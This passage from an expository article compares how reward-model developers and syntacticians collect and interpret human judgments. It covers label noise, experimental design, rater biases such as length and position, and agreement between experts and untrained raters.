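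Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random ones, which is milder than reversing them because about half of the random labels are correct by chance. Their reward model's average score on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, to 75.7% when half were, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all were. Moderate random error therefore lowers the score by a few points, which a developer could weigh against the cost of cleaner labels.

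Training a language model directly on preferences appears to be more fragile. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as the share of reversed labels grew, and that direct preference optimization was among the most sensitive methods. Methods that allow for wrong labels held up better. The best of them used features of each pair, such as the length of the responses, to estimate how likely its label was to be wrong. The researchers had used such features to generate the reversals, so the method may do less well on real errors with less regular causes.

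The benefit of more pairs also depends on whether they have been checked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller starting set brought almost no improvement. After people and models checked and filtered the data, 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automatic methods handled the remaining tens of millions.

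This need not contradict the arithmetic, which always favours more pairs but assumes that the extra labels are as accurate as the first and that their errors are random. Pairs gathered from many existing datasets can share consistent errors and may repeat comparisons the model has already learned. Checking also removed pairs, so the improvement can't be credited to better labels alone.

### Noisy labels in the test set

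Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the response that raters chose. If the test labels contain errors, even a perfect reward model will fall short of 100%. Let a be the model's true accuracy and t the accuracy of the labels. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = at + (1 − a)(1 − t)

If each test label is right 75% of the time, the majority of three labels is right 84% of the time. Scored against these majority labels, a model that is right 90% of the time would get 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16, or about 77.5%, and a perfect model would get 84%. Scored against single labels, the two models would get 70% and 75%.

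The formula holds only if the model and the raters make independent errors. A model trained on similar raters may well share their mistakes, such as favoring long answers. In the extreme case, the model errs only on pairs that the majority also gets wrong. The same model, right 90% of the time, would then score about 94%. A high score can therefore mean that the model has learned either what people value or the mistakes they make.

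A developer can estimate the ceiling by having a second, independent group label part of the test set. If single labels from the two groups agree 62.5% of the time, the formula for agreement gives an accuracy of 75%. This check costs little, but it can't detect errors that both groups share. To detect those, the developer needs pairs whose better response is known for some other reason, such as a mistake planted in the other response.

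Label errors also make it harder to tell two reward models apart. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of the test pairs, and the better one is right on 60% of those, which gives it a lead of two percentage points. Only the disagreements help separate the models, so the formula for choices applies again. With perfect labels, telling them apart takes 194 disagreements, or about 1,940 test pairs. With single labels at 75% accuracy, the better model appears to be right on only 55% of the disagreements, and the test needs about 7,830 pairs. Using the majority of three labels for each pair reduces that to about 4,130 pairs but requires 12,390 labels. Single labels are therefore cheaper if the developer has enough prompts, and majorities are better when suitable prompts are scarce.

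Many published comparisons fall short of these numbers. Card, Henderson and colleagues found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that underpowered experiments were common in language technology research, which makes it easy to mistake noise for progress and to exaggerate real improvements.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) makes a stronger case for repeated labels in testing. It resampled raters as well as items to estimate how much a result would change with different people. Differences that had looked significant became less so, and establishing them required larger budgets. Collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to establish them when combined with measures that compare the whole spread of answers to an item. A single label can't show a spread, so the advantage of repeats depends partly on what the developer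 measures. The data were safety and toxicity ratings, not choices between responses, and the analysis requires a record of which rater gave each answer, which many public datasets leave out.

A test budget can also go towards more responses per prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated raters who sorted several responses to each prompt with a fixed number of comparisons, then checked how well a reward model's accuracy on the resulting test set predicted its usefulness. Including more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor when the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, though the benefit soon diminished if the budget was small. The extra responses brought no significant advantage when the reward model was used to train another model by reinforcement learning.

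## Choosing and arranging what is compared

Collecting more judgments makes an answer more precise, but it doesn't fix a badly designed comparison. If the acceptable sentence in every pair is also the shorter one, even judgments from a thousand raters won't show whether grammar or length made the difference. Linguists prevent this problem mainly by how they write and arrange the sentences before collecting any judgments.

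### Building a judgment experiment

Most experiments start from a minimal pair. *What did you claim that John bought?* and *What did you make the claim that John bought?* share nearly all their words, so any difference in acceptability probably comes from the added noun, *the claim*. A single pair can still mislead. Suppose a linguist finds that *Which book did you make the claim that John bought?* sounds better than the same question with *what*, and concludes that *which book* repairs this kind of sentence. Perhaps *which book* improves every question. To find out, Schütze and Sprouse recommend a factorial design, which crosses the two features to give four sentence types. Here they are with invented average ratings on a seven-point scale:

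| | *What* | *Which book* |
|---|---|---|
| *… did you claim that John bought?* | A: 6.0 | B: 6.2 |
| *… did you make the claim that John bought?* | C: 2.5 | D: 3.5 |

*Which book* raises the ordinary question's rating by 0.2 points and the faulty one's by 1.0, so only the 0.8-point difference is specific to the faulty type.

The result of comparing two sentence types might depend on the particular words used. Schütze and Sprouse therefore advise writing at least eight versions of each type with different words. Sprouse and colleagues did this for 300 types, which made 2,400 sentences. If a contrast appears in only one of the eight versions, the words in that version are probably the cause.

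With several versions, the linguist has to decide who sees which. A rater who has just judged *What did you claim that John bought?* may judge the version with *make the claim* by comparison with it, or simply notice what the experiment is about. A Latin square prevents this. It distributes the four types over four sets of words and four lists, and each rater gets one list:

| Words | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
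|---|---|---|---|---|
| *John bought* | A | B | C | D |
| *Mary read* | B | C | D | A |
| *Tom borrowed* | C | D | A | B |
| *Sue lost* | D | A | B | C |

A rater with List 1 sees *What did you claim that John bought?*, *Which book did you claim that Mary read?*, *What did you make the claim that Tom borrowed?* and *Which book did you make the claim that Sue lost?* Every rater judges all four sentence types, each with a different name and final verb.

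The square also cancels the effects of particular words. Suppose raters score any sentence containing *Sue lost* one point lower. Those words appear once in each type, so they lower all four averages by a quarter of a point and don't change the differences between them. If everyone had received List 1, type D's average would have dropped by the full point, and the drop would have looked like an effect of grammar.

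Fillers, which are sentences unrelated to the research question, make it harder for raters to guess which construction is under study and encourage them to use the whole scale. *Acceptability Ratings in Linguistics*, a practical guide, recommends as many fillers as test sentences, with a wide range of quality, because adding many excellent sentences can shift the ratings of the others. Sprouse and colleagues used no fillers. Each of their rating questionnaires had 100 different sentence types, half of them expected to sound good, so the test sentences already served the same purposes as fillers.

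Linguists also shuffle the sentences, since raters tire towards the end and may rate a construction higher after seeing it repeatedly. Many constrain the shuffle so that related sentences never follow each other. In a forced choice, they put the better sentence first and second equally often. Sprouse and colleagues showed each contrast in one order on four of their eight lists and in the reverse order on the other four. A rater who always picks the top sentence then adds equally to both sides, which weakens the measured preference but doesn't bias it.

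### Sentences without their counterparts

These devices mostly serve comparisons between related sentences. In *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, Juzek and Häussler (2020) tested published sentences individually. They drew 100 sentences at random from *Linguistic Inquiry* articles of 2001 to 2010, the journal and decade that Sprouse and colleagues had used. In the articles, 50 of the sentences had an asterisk, meaning unacceptable, and the other 50 were unmarked. All 100 came from articles that also used in-between marks such as "?", so an asterisk should have meant a clearly bad sentence. The 111 native speakers of American English who remained after exclusions rated every sentence on a seven-point scale.

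Twenty of the 100 sentences had an average on the wrong side of the scale's midpoint, given their published judgments, or 15 after conversion to z-scores. Experiments on pairs from the same journal had disagreed with the published judgments only about 5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.457. For a set that is half good and half bad, that corresponds to about 73% of individual ratings falling on the expected side, excluding ratings of exactly 4. *I read something yesterday John had recommended* averaged 6.08 despite its asterisk in the literature, while the unmarked *There will arrive a man tomorrow* averaged 3.33. When ranked, the averages rose almost in a straight line, with many between 3 and 5, rather than forming a good cluster and a bad one.

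Sprouse and colleagues had already argued that syntacticians mostly make claims about pairs of sentences. In their sample, 79% of the marked sentences appeared in the article beside an explicit control sentence, and the discussion implied one for the rest. They quote the syntacticians Željko Bošković and Howard Lasnik, who described their judgments as "relative rather than absolute". For example, the published claim about the recommendation sentence was that it needs the word *that*, as in *I read something yesterday that John had recommended*. Its average rating of 6.08 leaves room for the version with *that* to score higher, so the contrast could be real even if the asterisk was too harsh.

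They also judged each sentence type on its own, using the cutoff that best separated the marked sentences from the unmarked ones. Even the best cutoff misclassified 27 of 285 sentence types (9.5%) in the Likert ratings and 28 (9.8%) in the magnitude estimates. These were 30 different types in all, and 13 of them belonged to pairs that had matched the published judgment in all six two-sided tests. Some of the errors may come from the linguists' marks, since one author may use an asterisk where another would use a question mark, and published marks can't be converted to z-scores to remove such differences.

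Juzek and Häussler answer that they used only the extreme marks. If even those vary from author to author, they argue, linguists can't safely build on one another's judgments. They also dispute that syntax is only about pairs. Theorists rank three or more kinds of sentence, and they often discuss acceptable sentences that have no unacceptable partner.

The two studies conflict less than their figures of 5% and 20% suggest. Sprouse and colleagues fitted their cutoff to the data and averaged over eight wordings. Juzek and Häussler used a fixed midpoint and one wording per sentence, so the effect of an unlucky choice of words was not averaged out. The 5% also comes from forced choices, the most sensitive format. In the Likert ratings and magnitude estimates, results for the pairs differed from the published judgments 7–8% of the time by two-sided tests and 10–11% by Bayesian ones, roughly as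 often as results for the single sentences did.

### Can reward scores be compared across prompts?

Forced choices can rank items from different pairs only when the pairs share an item. For example, if raters choose A over B and B over C, the three rank in the order A, B, C. Pairs of responses to different prompts never share a response, so the choices in ordinary preference data can't rank a response to one prompt against a response to another.

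Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Then the scores

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

fit the labels exactly as well as the original ones, because both responses in each pair receive the same addition. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, include this freedom in a theorem about what preference labels can determine. Suppose the two Everest answers score 1.5 and 0.5, and two limericks written for another prompt score 4.5 and 3.5. Subtracting 5 from both limericks changes no predicted choice, but it moves the worse limerick from above the correct Everest answer to below both Everest answers.

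In practice, a reward model is a single network that can't add an arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt, so its scores may be roughly comparable between similar prompts. If they aren't, no label will correct them.

For RLHF this does no harm in principle. The ideal result of the training gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the model before training and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, and the factor disappears when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt is equally safe, and so is comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts. The trouble starts when a developer applies one cutoff to responses from all prompts, or concludes from higher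 scores that a model writes better limericks than physics.

A common scale requires information from outside the pairs. Linguists have the same difficulty with ratings, and *Standardized fillers for gradient benchmarking in acceptability judgment* (Schiele, 2026) proposes using the same filler sentences in different experiments as a common benchmark. A developer could similarly have raters score a fixed set of reference responses in every batch. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) calibrates language models' judgments across search queries with item response theory, a family of statistical models for comparing people who answered different test questions. Raters could also compare answers to different prompts by judging which one served its user better. Langsford and colleagues similarly built a single scale from random sentence pairs, but people may find it much harder to judge responses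 that way.

### What sways a preference label

Raters judge whole responses, and anything visible can influence them. In MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair, Ferrara and colleagues looked at pairs in which one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer response won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists, did equally well against those without it.

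The difference in length is much smaller in other data. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, but those averages include many pairs of nearly equal length, in which length could hardly matter. The effect also varies with the language and the question. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, choosing them 85.6% of the time when judging relevance.

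None of these figures measures bias by itself, because longer answers are often more complete. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, exaggeration slightly reduced people's preference for a response (a correlation of −0.12) but raised a strong reward model's preference for it (+0.36). Lists were an exception, because the reward models' strong preference for them mostly matched people's.

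People don't seem to want padding for its own sake, and some of the 73% preference for longer answers in MultiPref probably reflects better content. The reward models presumably learned from examples where features such as structure and jargon went together with quality. In a sample of their training data, raters chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it.

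There is less evidence on confident tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, but reports no measurements. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence on people's related habit of favouring responses that match the user's beliefs, sometimes over truthful ones.

The best recent figures on screen position come from AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* showed them each pair in both orders, and they favoured the first response on every criterion and in all four languages. On overall quality, they chose whichever response came first in both orders for 16.4% of pairs, and whichever came second for 5.4%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of judgments on long answers, also found that some AI judges performed worse when the answers were swapped. These results don't show how strongly position affects people. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a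 French government website where the public compares chatbots, lists some likely influences on human voters. The opening of a response may count too much, a faster response may seem more reliable, and some people may vote without reading both.

Balancing the positions takes so little effort that a developer can do it without waiting for better evidence. Suppose raters score a response 0.4 higher when it comes first, and A is truly 0.4 ahead of B. Raters then choose A 69% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If A always comes first, the estimated gap is 0.8, twice the true one. If A comes first half the time, it wins 59.5% overall, and the estimated gap is 0.38. For the same reason, a developer who compares a new model with an old one should not always put the new one on the left, and should wait until both responses are complete before displaying either.

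### Matching and crossing responses

The short, correct answer about Everest and the long, wrong one differ in both length and correctness, so a choice between them doesn't show how much raters care about each. A factorial design would use four answers, one for each combination of length and correctness. Suppose raters choose the correct answer over a wrong one of the same length 82% of the time, a gap of 1.5 in log-odds, and the long answer over a short one that gives the same temperature 73% of the time, a gap of 1.0. If the two effects simply add up, the short, correct answer should beat the long, wrong one by 0.5, or 62% of the time. If it wins only 45% of the time, the effects don't simply add up, perhaps because raters not only prefer longer answers but also miss the mistake more often in them.

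The developer would need many prompts, just as a linguist needs many wordings, and could use a Latin square to assign each rater only one of these comparisons per prompt. Otherwise, a rater who sees both 70 °C and 85 °C for the same mountain will start checking temperatures.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used a crossed design for coding questions, varying the type of prompt, the pair of models, and whether raters should have a novice or an advanced developer in mind. Every rater received the same two items as a common reference, and each of the other items went to exactly two raters.

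Matched pairs can also go into the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the exaggerated response always counted as the worse one, and trained the reward models further. The average difference between how often models and people preferred exaggerated responses fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement between models and people on individual pairs fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two measures can differ because a model can prefer long responses as often as people do, but in different pairs.

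Correcting a bias in the data can also create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models trained on data curated to remove the preference for length scored concise wrong answers above correct ones.

### Correcting for bias in the model

Ferrara and colleagues leave the pairs as they are and add a bias term to the model of the rater's choice:

P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B + θ(a_A − a_B))

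Here a is 1 if a response has the feature, such as being much longer than the other, and 0 if it doesn't. The number θ measures how strongly raters favour the feature, and training estimates it together with the scores. If raters choose the long answer 73% of the time and θ is 0.8, the bias accounts for 0.8 of the gap of 0.99. The remaining 0.19 counts as quality and corresponds to a 55% preference. When both responses have the feature, or neither does, the term is zero.

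In a test with planted biases, simulated raters favoured responses signed with women's names. Ordinary direct preference optimization raised a small model's share of women's names from about half to 96%, and the corrected version brought it back to about 55%. Across two biases and two models, the correction removed 81–95% of the shift. With the real raters of MultiPref, ordinary training lengthened a small model's answers by an average of 96 tokens (word fragments), and the correction removed about half of that increase. A rival method that penalizes length directly removed 77% of the increase, but its model favoured the shorter response too often.

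The labels can't show whether half is the right amount. If the score of every long response rises by some number c and every rater's θ falls by c, all the predicted choices stay the same. The same labels are therefore consistent with treating length as a merit or as a prejudice the raters share. With enough overlap between raters, the labels do show how much more one rater favours length than another, but the developer has to decide how to treat the shared part. By default, the method of Ferrara and colleagues keeps whatever habits the model had before preference training.

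The method also removes only the biases that the developer specifies. When Ferrara and colleagues ran the length penalty at its published strength, the answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose to 70%, higher than after ordinary training. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this as a general pattern: suppressing one shortcut pushes the model towards others. It lists flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length, so a developer who corrects for length should measure those too.

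### What close matching costs

Two responses can rarely differ in only one respect. Juzek and Häussler note that this is impossible even for *It is raining* and *It are raining*, which differ in sound as well as agreement. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a response about the benefits of exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information and more technical language. To limit such side effects, they had a language model rewrite each response twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it, and compared the two rewrites, so that both carried whatever traces rewriting leaves.

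Matching two responses on length, tone and structure makes it harder to choose between them. The remaining difference may be slight, and a slight preference takes many more judgments to detect. Seeing two nearly identical responses may also lead raters to notice a difference that no user would. Mixing in ordinary pairs as fillers would make the feature being tested less obvious.

A reward model has to score responses from a model in training, which differ in many ways at once. Training it only on matched pairs doesn't teach it how to weigh an error against a clear explanation. Most training pairs should therefore be natural ones, with a smaller matched set to test the reward model and perhaps correct it. This is an inference, since none of these studies varied the proportion of matched pairs.

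### Choosing pairs by expected difficulty

Developers can usually generate far more pairs than they can pay people to judge, so they have to choose which ones to label. Zhao warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse distinctions, such as format, but not subtle ones about truthfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one label gives about the gap between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that raters choose response A. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.20 when p is 73% and 0.05 when p is 95%, so a label on an evenly matched pair gives about five times as much information as a label on a very easy one.

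However, biases matter most in close pairs. If two answers are equally good and raters favour the longer one by 0.99 log-odds, it wins 73% of the time. If the shorter answer is better by 3 log-odds, the same bias only reduces its win rate from 95% to 88%. A dataset made up entirely of close pairs could therefore teach the reward model to strongly favour length.

A mixture of easy and hard pairs is safer. For a study of persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) scored 5,000 arguments with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to an AI judge's choices, then selected 50 pairs for people to judge: 17 with a score gap below 1, 17 with a gap between 1 and 2, and 16 with a larger gap. If the scores were right and people chose as the AI judge did, the higher-scored argument would win less than 73% of the time in the first group and at least 88% in the last. Comparing these predictions with people's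 actual choices shows whether the pairs were as easy or hard as predicted.

The predictions carry the AI judge's biases, so a pair may look easy only because one response is longer. Filtering can cause a related problem. *From Feelings to Metrics* dropped pairs on which its three AI judges didn't agree enough about the winner. That saves money, but people will probably agree with the AI judges more often on the remaining pairs than on ordinary ones.

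Selecting pairs by difficulty also changes what an average score means. Suppose a reward model is right on 60% of close pairs, 75% of medium ones and 90% of easy ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it scores 75%. If pairs in actual use are 20% close, 30% medium and 50% easy, its accuracy in use is 79.5%. The developer should therefore record how common each group was before selection, so that the results can be reweighted, and keep some pairs chosen purely at random as a check.

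## Experts and untrained judges

After choosing the pairs, a developer needs people to judge them. In syntax, linguists long relied on their own judgments for the articles they wrote, as the most expert judges available. Critics argued that this expertise caused errors, and researchers eventually measured how often linguists and untrained speakers disagree, and about which sentences.

### The charge of bias

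*Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research* (Gibson and Fedorenko, 2010) describes several ways theory can distort a judgment. A researcher who hopes for a result tends to find fault with evidence against it, for example by deciding that a speaker who disagrees must have a different dialect. Colleagues who know the hypothesis may use it to settle difficult cases. People may also pick up on the researcher's reactions and try to please, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

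Their main example concerns questions with several question words. Linguists had reported that *What did who buy where?* sounds better than *What did who buy?*, and several theories relied on this difference, but controlled experiments did not find it. In a longer paper, *The Need for Quantitative Methods in Syntax and Semantics Research* (2010), they add that researchers with stricter standards will ignore results collected so loosely, and that online marketplaces have made experiments on English easy to run.

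The best-known early evidence that linguists judge sentences differently from other people is weaker than it looks. In 1973 N. J. Spencer showed 150 sentences from articles on syntax to psychology students and to graduate students who had studied some grammar. *Are Linguists Better Subjects?*, by Culbertson and Gross, reports that both groups disagreed with the article's author on 59 sentences and one group disagreed on 14 more, for a total of nearly half. But Spencer compared each group's consensus with a single linguist's opinion, so the result doesn't show that linguists as a group differ from other people. Many of the sentences may also have needed an unusual context to sound natural. A Dutch study from 1977 found a correlation of 0.89 between linguists' and other people's judgments of word order, but no major theoretical dispute depended on those sentences, so the linguists had little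 reason to be biased.

In a reply to Gibson and Fedorenko, Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff accepted that bias is a danger but argued that testing every judgment would cripple research, especially on languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They also pointed out that an experiment can lack a necessary control. They themselves judged *Peter was trying to remember what who carried last week* to be worse than the same sentence without *last week*. If any extra phrase makes the sentence worse, a third question word may still help, and the experiments may not have detected this.

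Another defence, from the linguist Colin Phillips, is that published judgments have already passed many informal checks. Conference audiences and journal reviewers object to examples that sound wrong, and later researchers ignore the doubtful ones that remain. If he is right, few published judgments should fail when untrained speakers test them. Critics had mostly tested examples they chose themselves, so their results can't show how common failures are.

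### A random sample of published judgments

Sprouse and colleagues tested the defence on randomly drawn sentences. They had undergraduates with little training in linguistics identify the examples in ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, so that the researchers' own theories couldn't influence which ones counted. They estimated that those issues contained about 3,635 English examples, of which roughly 1,743 (48%) were plain judgments of acceptability. The study doesn't cover the rest, which concerned what a sentence means, who a pronoun refers to, how a sentence sounds with a particular intonation, or patterns limited to a few words.

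The 936 untrained participants formed three groups of 312, one for each response format, and every sentence type got 104 judgments in each format. The published analysis covers 148 contrasts. These are the rates of agreement with the journal from a manuscript version that covers 149:

| Analysis | Forced choice | Likert scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the difference only | 97% | 97% | 99% |
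| One-tailed test | 94–95% | 93% | 93% |
| Two-tailed test | 94% | 93% | 92–93% |
| Mixed-effects model | 95% | 87–89% | 85–87% |
| Bayes factor | 94% | 89–90% | 89–90% |

The ranges depend on whether borderline results count as agreement. A mixed-effects model allows for variation among wordings as well as among people, and a Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses explain the data. Both methods require stronger evidence to count a difference as real, which explains most of the spread between 85% and 99%. In magnitude estimation, for example, only two contrasts went against the published judgment. Most of the others that failed the mixed-effects model were in the expected direction but not clear enough to pass.

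Sprouse and colleagues prefer the 95% estimate, from forced choices analysed with a mixed-effects model, because forced choice is the most sensitive format and the closest to what linguists do when they compare two sentences. The estimate has a margin of error of five to six percentage points because they tested only a sample of the journal's examples.

Eight contrasts failed by that standard. In two of them, participants in all three formats preferred the sentence that the linguist had marked as worse. In one, they preferred *There is likely a man to appear*, which the linguist had rejected, to *There is likely to appear a man*, which the linguist had accepted. The other reversal came from a 2003 article by Phillips himself. He told Sprouse and colleagues that the participants' preference, if correct, could *help* his main argument, because he had needed to explain away the published judgment.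 That judgment is therefore hard to explain as bias in favour of his theory.

An agreement rate doesn't show who is right when linguists and untrained readers disagree. The linguist may have been misled by theory, or the reader may have missed the intonation that makes the sentence acceptable. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right either, since an awkward choice of words could mislead everyone in the same way. But if the journal had replaced its authors' judgments of this kind with forced-choice experiments, only about one contrast in 20 would have come out differently.

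### The second sample

Mahowald and colleagues tested another 100 contrasts from the same articles in two formats. In each format, 92 contrasts showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Eighty-nine did so in both formats and 95 in at least one, so the result for six contrasts depended on the format.

Six contrasts also gave opposite results in the two formats. Participants rated the sentence favored by the published judgment higher, but they chose the other sentence more often in the forced choice. The difference was significant only in the ratings for three of these contrasts and only in the choices for two others. Some of the conflicts may be due to chance, and others may come from showing the sentences side by side, as with the burnt and green leaves.

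Mahowald and colleagues excluded participants who chose the linguists' published preference in fewer than 60% of pairs, reasoning that they were probably not doing the task. Most participants chose it far more often, so this is a sensible check for random clicking. But it treats the linguists' judgments as correct, so it would also remove attentive people who disagreed with them, which can only raise the agreement rate.

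Mahowald and colleagues also question whether 95% is good enough. Sprouse and colleagues had compared the 5% of failures with the 5% risk of a false positive that psychologists usually accept. Mahowald and colleagues reply that a psychologist takes that risk after measuring each effect, whereas an informal judgment involves no measurement. The average article in the sample contained 33 English examples. At a failure rate of 5%, it would have 1.6 questionable ones, and if failures were independent, about 82% of articles would contain at least one.

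### Why easy cases inflate agreement

Many of the published contrasts were never in doubt. Sprouse and colleagues' sample included *I hate eating sushi* against *I seem eating sushi*, and *Wallace and Greg like each other* against *Each other like Wallace and Greg*, which no critic had accused linguists of getting wrong. A random sample therefore mixes judgments that anyone would confirm with the disputed ones that prompted the criticism.

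If w is the share of obvious contrasts, and untrained speakers confirm all of them, then

overall agreement = w + (1 − w) × agreement on the rest

An overall rate of 95% is compatible with very different rates for the hard cases:

| Obvious contrasts | Agreement on the rest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% |

Linzen and Oseki are linguists, one a native speaker of Hebrew and the other of Japanese. For *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, each picked 14 published contrasts in their native language that seemed doubtful. They added four uncontroversial contrasts per language as controls and recruited 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers through Facebook to rate the sentences from 1 to 7.

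All eight controls held by a wide margin. Seven of the 14 doubtful contrasts in Hebrew failed, as did four of the 14 in Japanese. In two of the Hebrew failures, speakers significantly preferred the sentence that the literature had rejected. One of the failed Hebrew contrasts included the equivalent of *Dan handed the envelope*. Its author had marked this sentence unacceptable because it doesn't say who received the envelope, but speakers rated it 6.74 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.86 for the version with a recipient.

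These experiments could reliably detect a difference of about half a point, so some of the failures may be real differences that were too small to detect. Participants also saw only one wording of each contrast. With 14 contrasts in each language, the gap between Hebrew and Japanese could easily be due to chance.

Linzen and Oseki suspect that informal checking works less well outside English because few people in a conference audience speak the language, and sometimes none of a journal's reviewers do. They report that all four Japanese judgments from specialist journals of East Asian linguistics held, while the four that failed came from books and general journals. That fits their explanation, but their study can't confirm it because nobody selected doubtful English contrasts in the same way. If doubtful English contrasts held as often as the ones they tested, 17 times out of 28, an overall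 rate of 95% would mean that only about one in eight published English contrasts was doubtful.

Linzen and Oseki's results also support the idea behind the defence. In each language, one linguist picked out a set of contrasts just by reading, and these failed far more often than a random sample. Linzen and Oseki therefore recommend an open system in which linguists flag judgments they doubt, with experiments only for the disputed ones. Their work shows that an expert's doubts are worth following up. It doesn't show that the judgments an expert accepts are safe, because they don't know how many bad ones they overlooked.

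### How expert judgments differ

The agreement rates show whether linguists and other people rank two sentences in the same order, but not whether both groups see the same size of difference between them. Dąbrowska (2010), in *Naive v. expert intuitions*, compared how 38 linguists and 38 students of English literature judged questions such as *What do you think the witness will say if they don't intervene?*, where *what* belongs to a later clause. In conversation, such questions nearly always follow a fixed pattern, with *do you think* or *did you say* near the start, but linguistics textbooks contain far more varied examples.

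On a five-point scale, the groups gave these average ratings:

| Sentence | Linguists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| *What do you think the witness will say if they don't intervene?* | 4.93 | 4.31 |
| *What would Claire believe that Jo thinks he said at the court hearing?* | 3.95 | 2.54 |
| *What did you say that works even better?* | 2.28 | 2.50 |

Each of these sentences represents a type, and each average covers four examples. Syntacticians class the second type as grammatical and the third as ungrammatical. Linguists gave the two types very different ratings, while students rated them about equally bad. Across the whole experiment, the gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences was 2.87 points for linguists and 1.69 for students.

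Dąbrowska offers two explanations. Linguists may believe that a rule applies whatever words fill the sentence, and so accept any question built like an acceptable one. Or they may have read so many unusual examples that these really do sound better to them. The linguists were also older and had more education, and many of those invited didn't respond. Dąbrowska asked the linguists to judge like ordinary speakers, which should have brought the groups closer together, but several said they found it extremely difficult to set their training aside.

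Exposure to example sentences seems to explain one difference among the linguists better than loyalty to a theory does. Sixteen worked in generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded, and 17 in rival approaches. The two groups differed significantly on only one sentence type, such as *What did Claire make the claim that she read in a book?* Generative grammar rules this type out, yet the generative linguists rated it higher than the others did. They often read such sentences in their literature, and repetition may have made the sentences sound less strange. Among earlier experiments with untrained people, one found that repetition had this effect for this sentence type and another found that it didn't.

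Expert knowledge may also matter less than practice with the task. Culbertson and Gross had 42 people rate 73 sentences, most of them typical textbook examples, from 1 (perfect) to 4 (terrible). They divided the raters into experienced syntacticians, students who had taken at least one syntax class, people who had studied another branch of cognitive science, and people with no such background. Agreement was similar within each of the first three groups, with average squared correlations of 0.48, 0.43 and 0.50. In the last group, it was only 0.20.

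A course in another branch of cognitive science teaches little syntax, but it familiarizes people with such experiments. Some participants with no background said they had rated a sentence lower because they could think of a better way to phrase it, or because they wouldn't use a particular word. They had apparently answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

The correlations between groups suggest that these beginners were noisy rather than applying a different standard. Their squared correlation with the syntacticians averaged 0.28, higher than their 0.20 with one another. If both groups shared the same underlying sense of the sentences and the beginners only added random error, the figure between groups should be about √(0.20 × 0.48), or 0.31, which is close to what Culbertson and Gross found. Each group had only seven members, so this is only weak evidence.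 The distinction matters because averaging over more people reduces noise but doesn't correct a difference in standards.

### Developers, specialists and crowd workers

Developers of AI systems have compared expert and ordinary raters mostly by counting how often two people choose the same response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison for Anthropic's early assistant. Anthropic had chosen its crowd workers for the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with its researchers. OpenAI had screened the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, partly by how closely their labels matched those of its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares these contractors with a second, unscreened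 group.

Two later projects used judges with more expertise or more time. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had graduate students check facts and re-judge a sample of the public's votes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare finished work in their own fields, such as reports and spreadsheets.

| Who agreed with whom | Year | Agreement |
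|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers | 2022 | 63% |
| OpenAI's screened contractors with one another | 2022 | 73% |
| OpenAI's unscreened contractors with one another | 2022 | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena's voters and graduate students | 2024 | 73–83% |
| Chatbot Arena's graduate students with one another | 2024 | 79–90% |
| GDPval's professionals with one another | 2025 | 71% |

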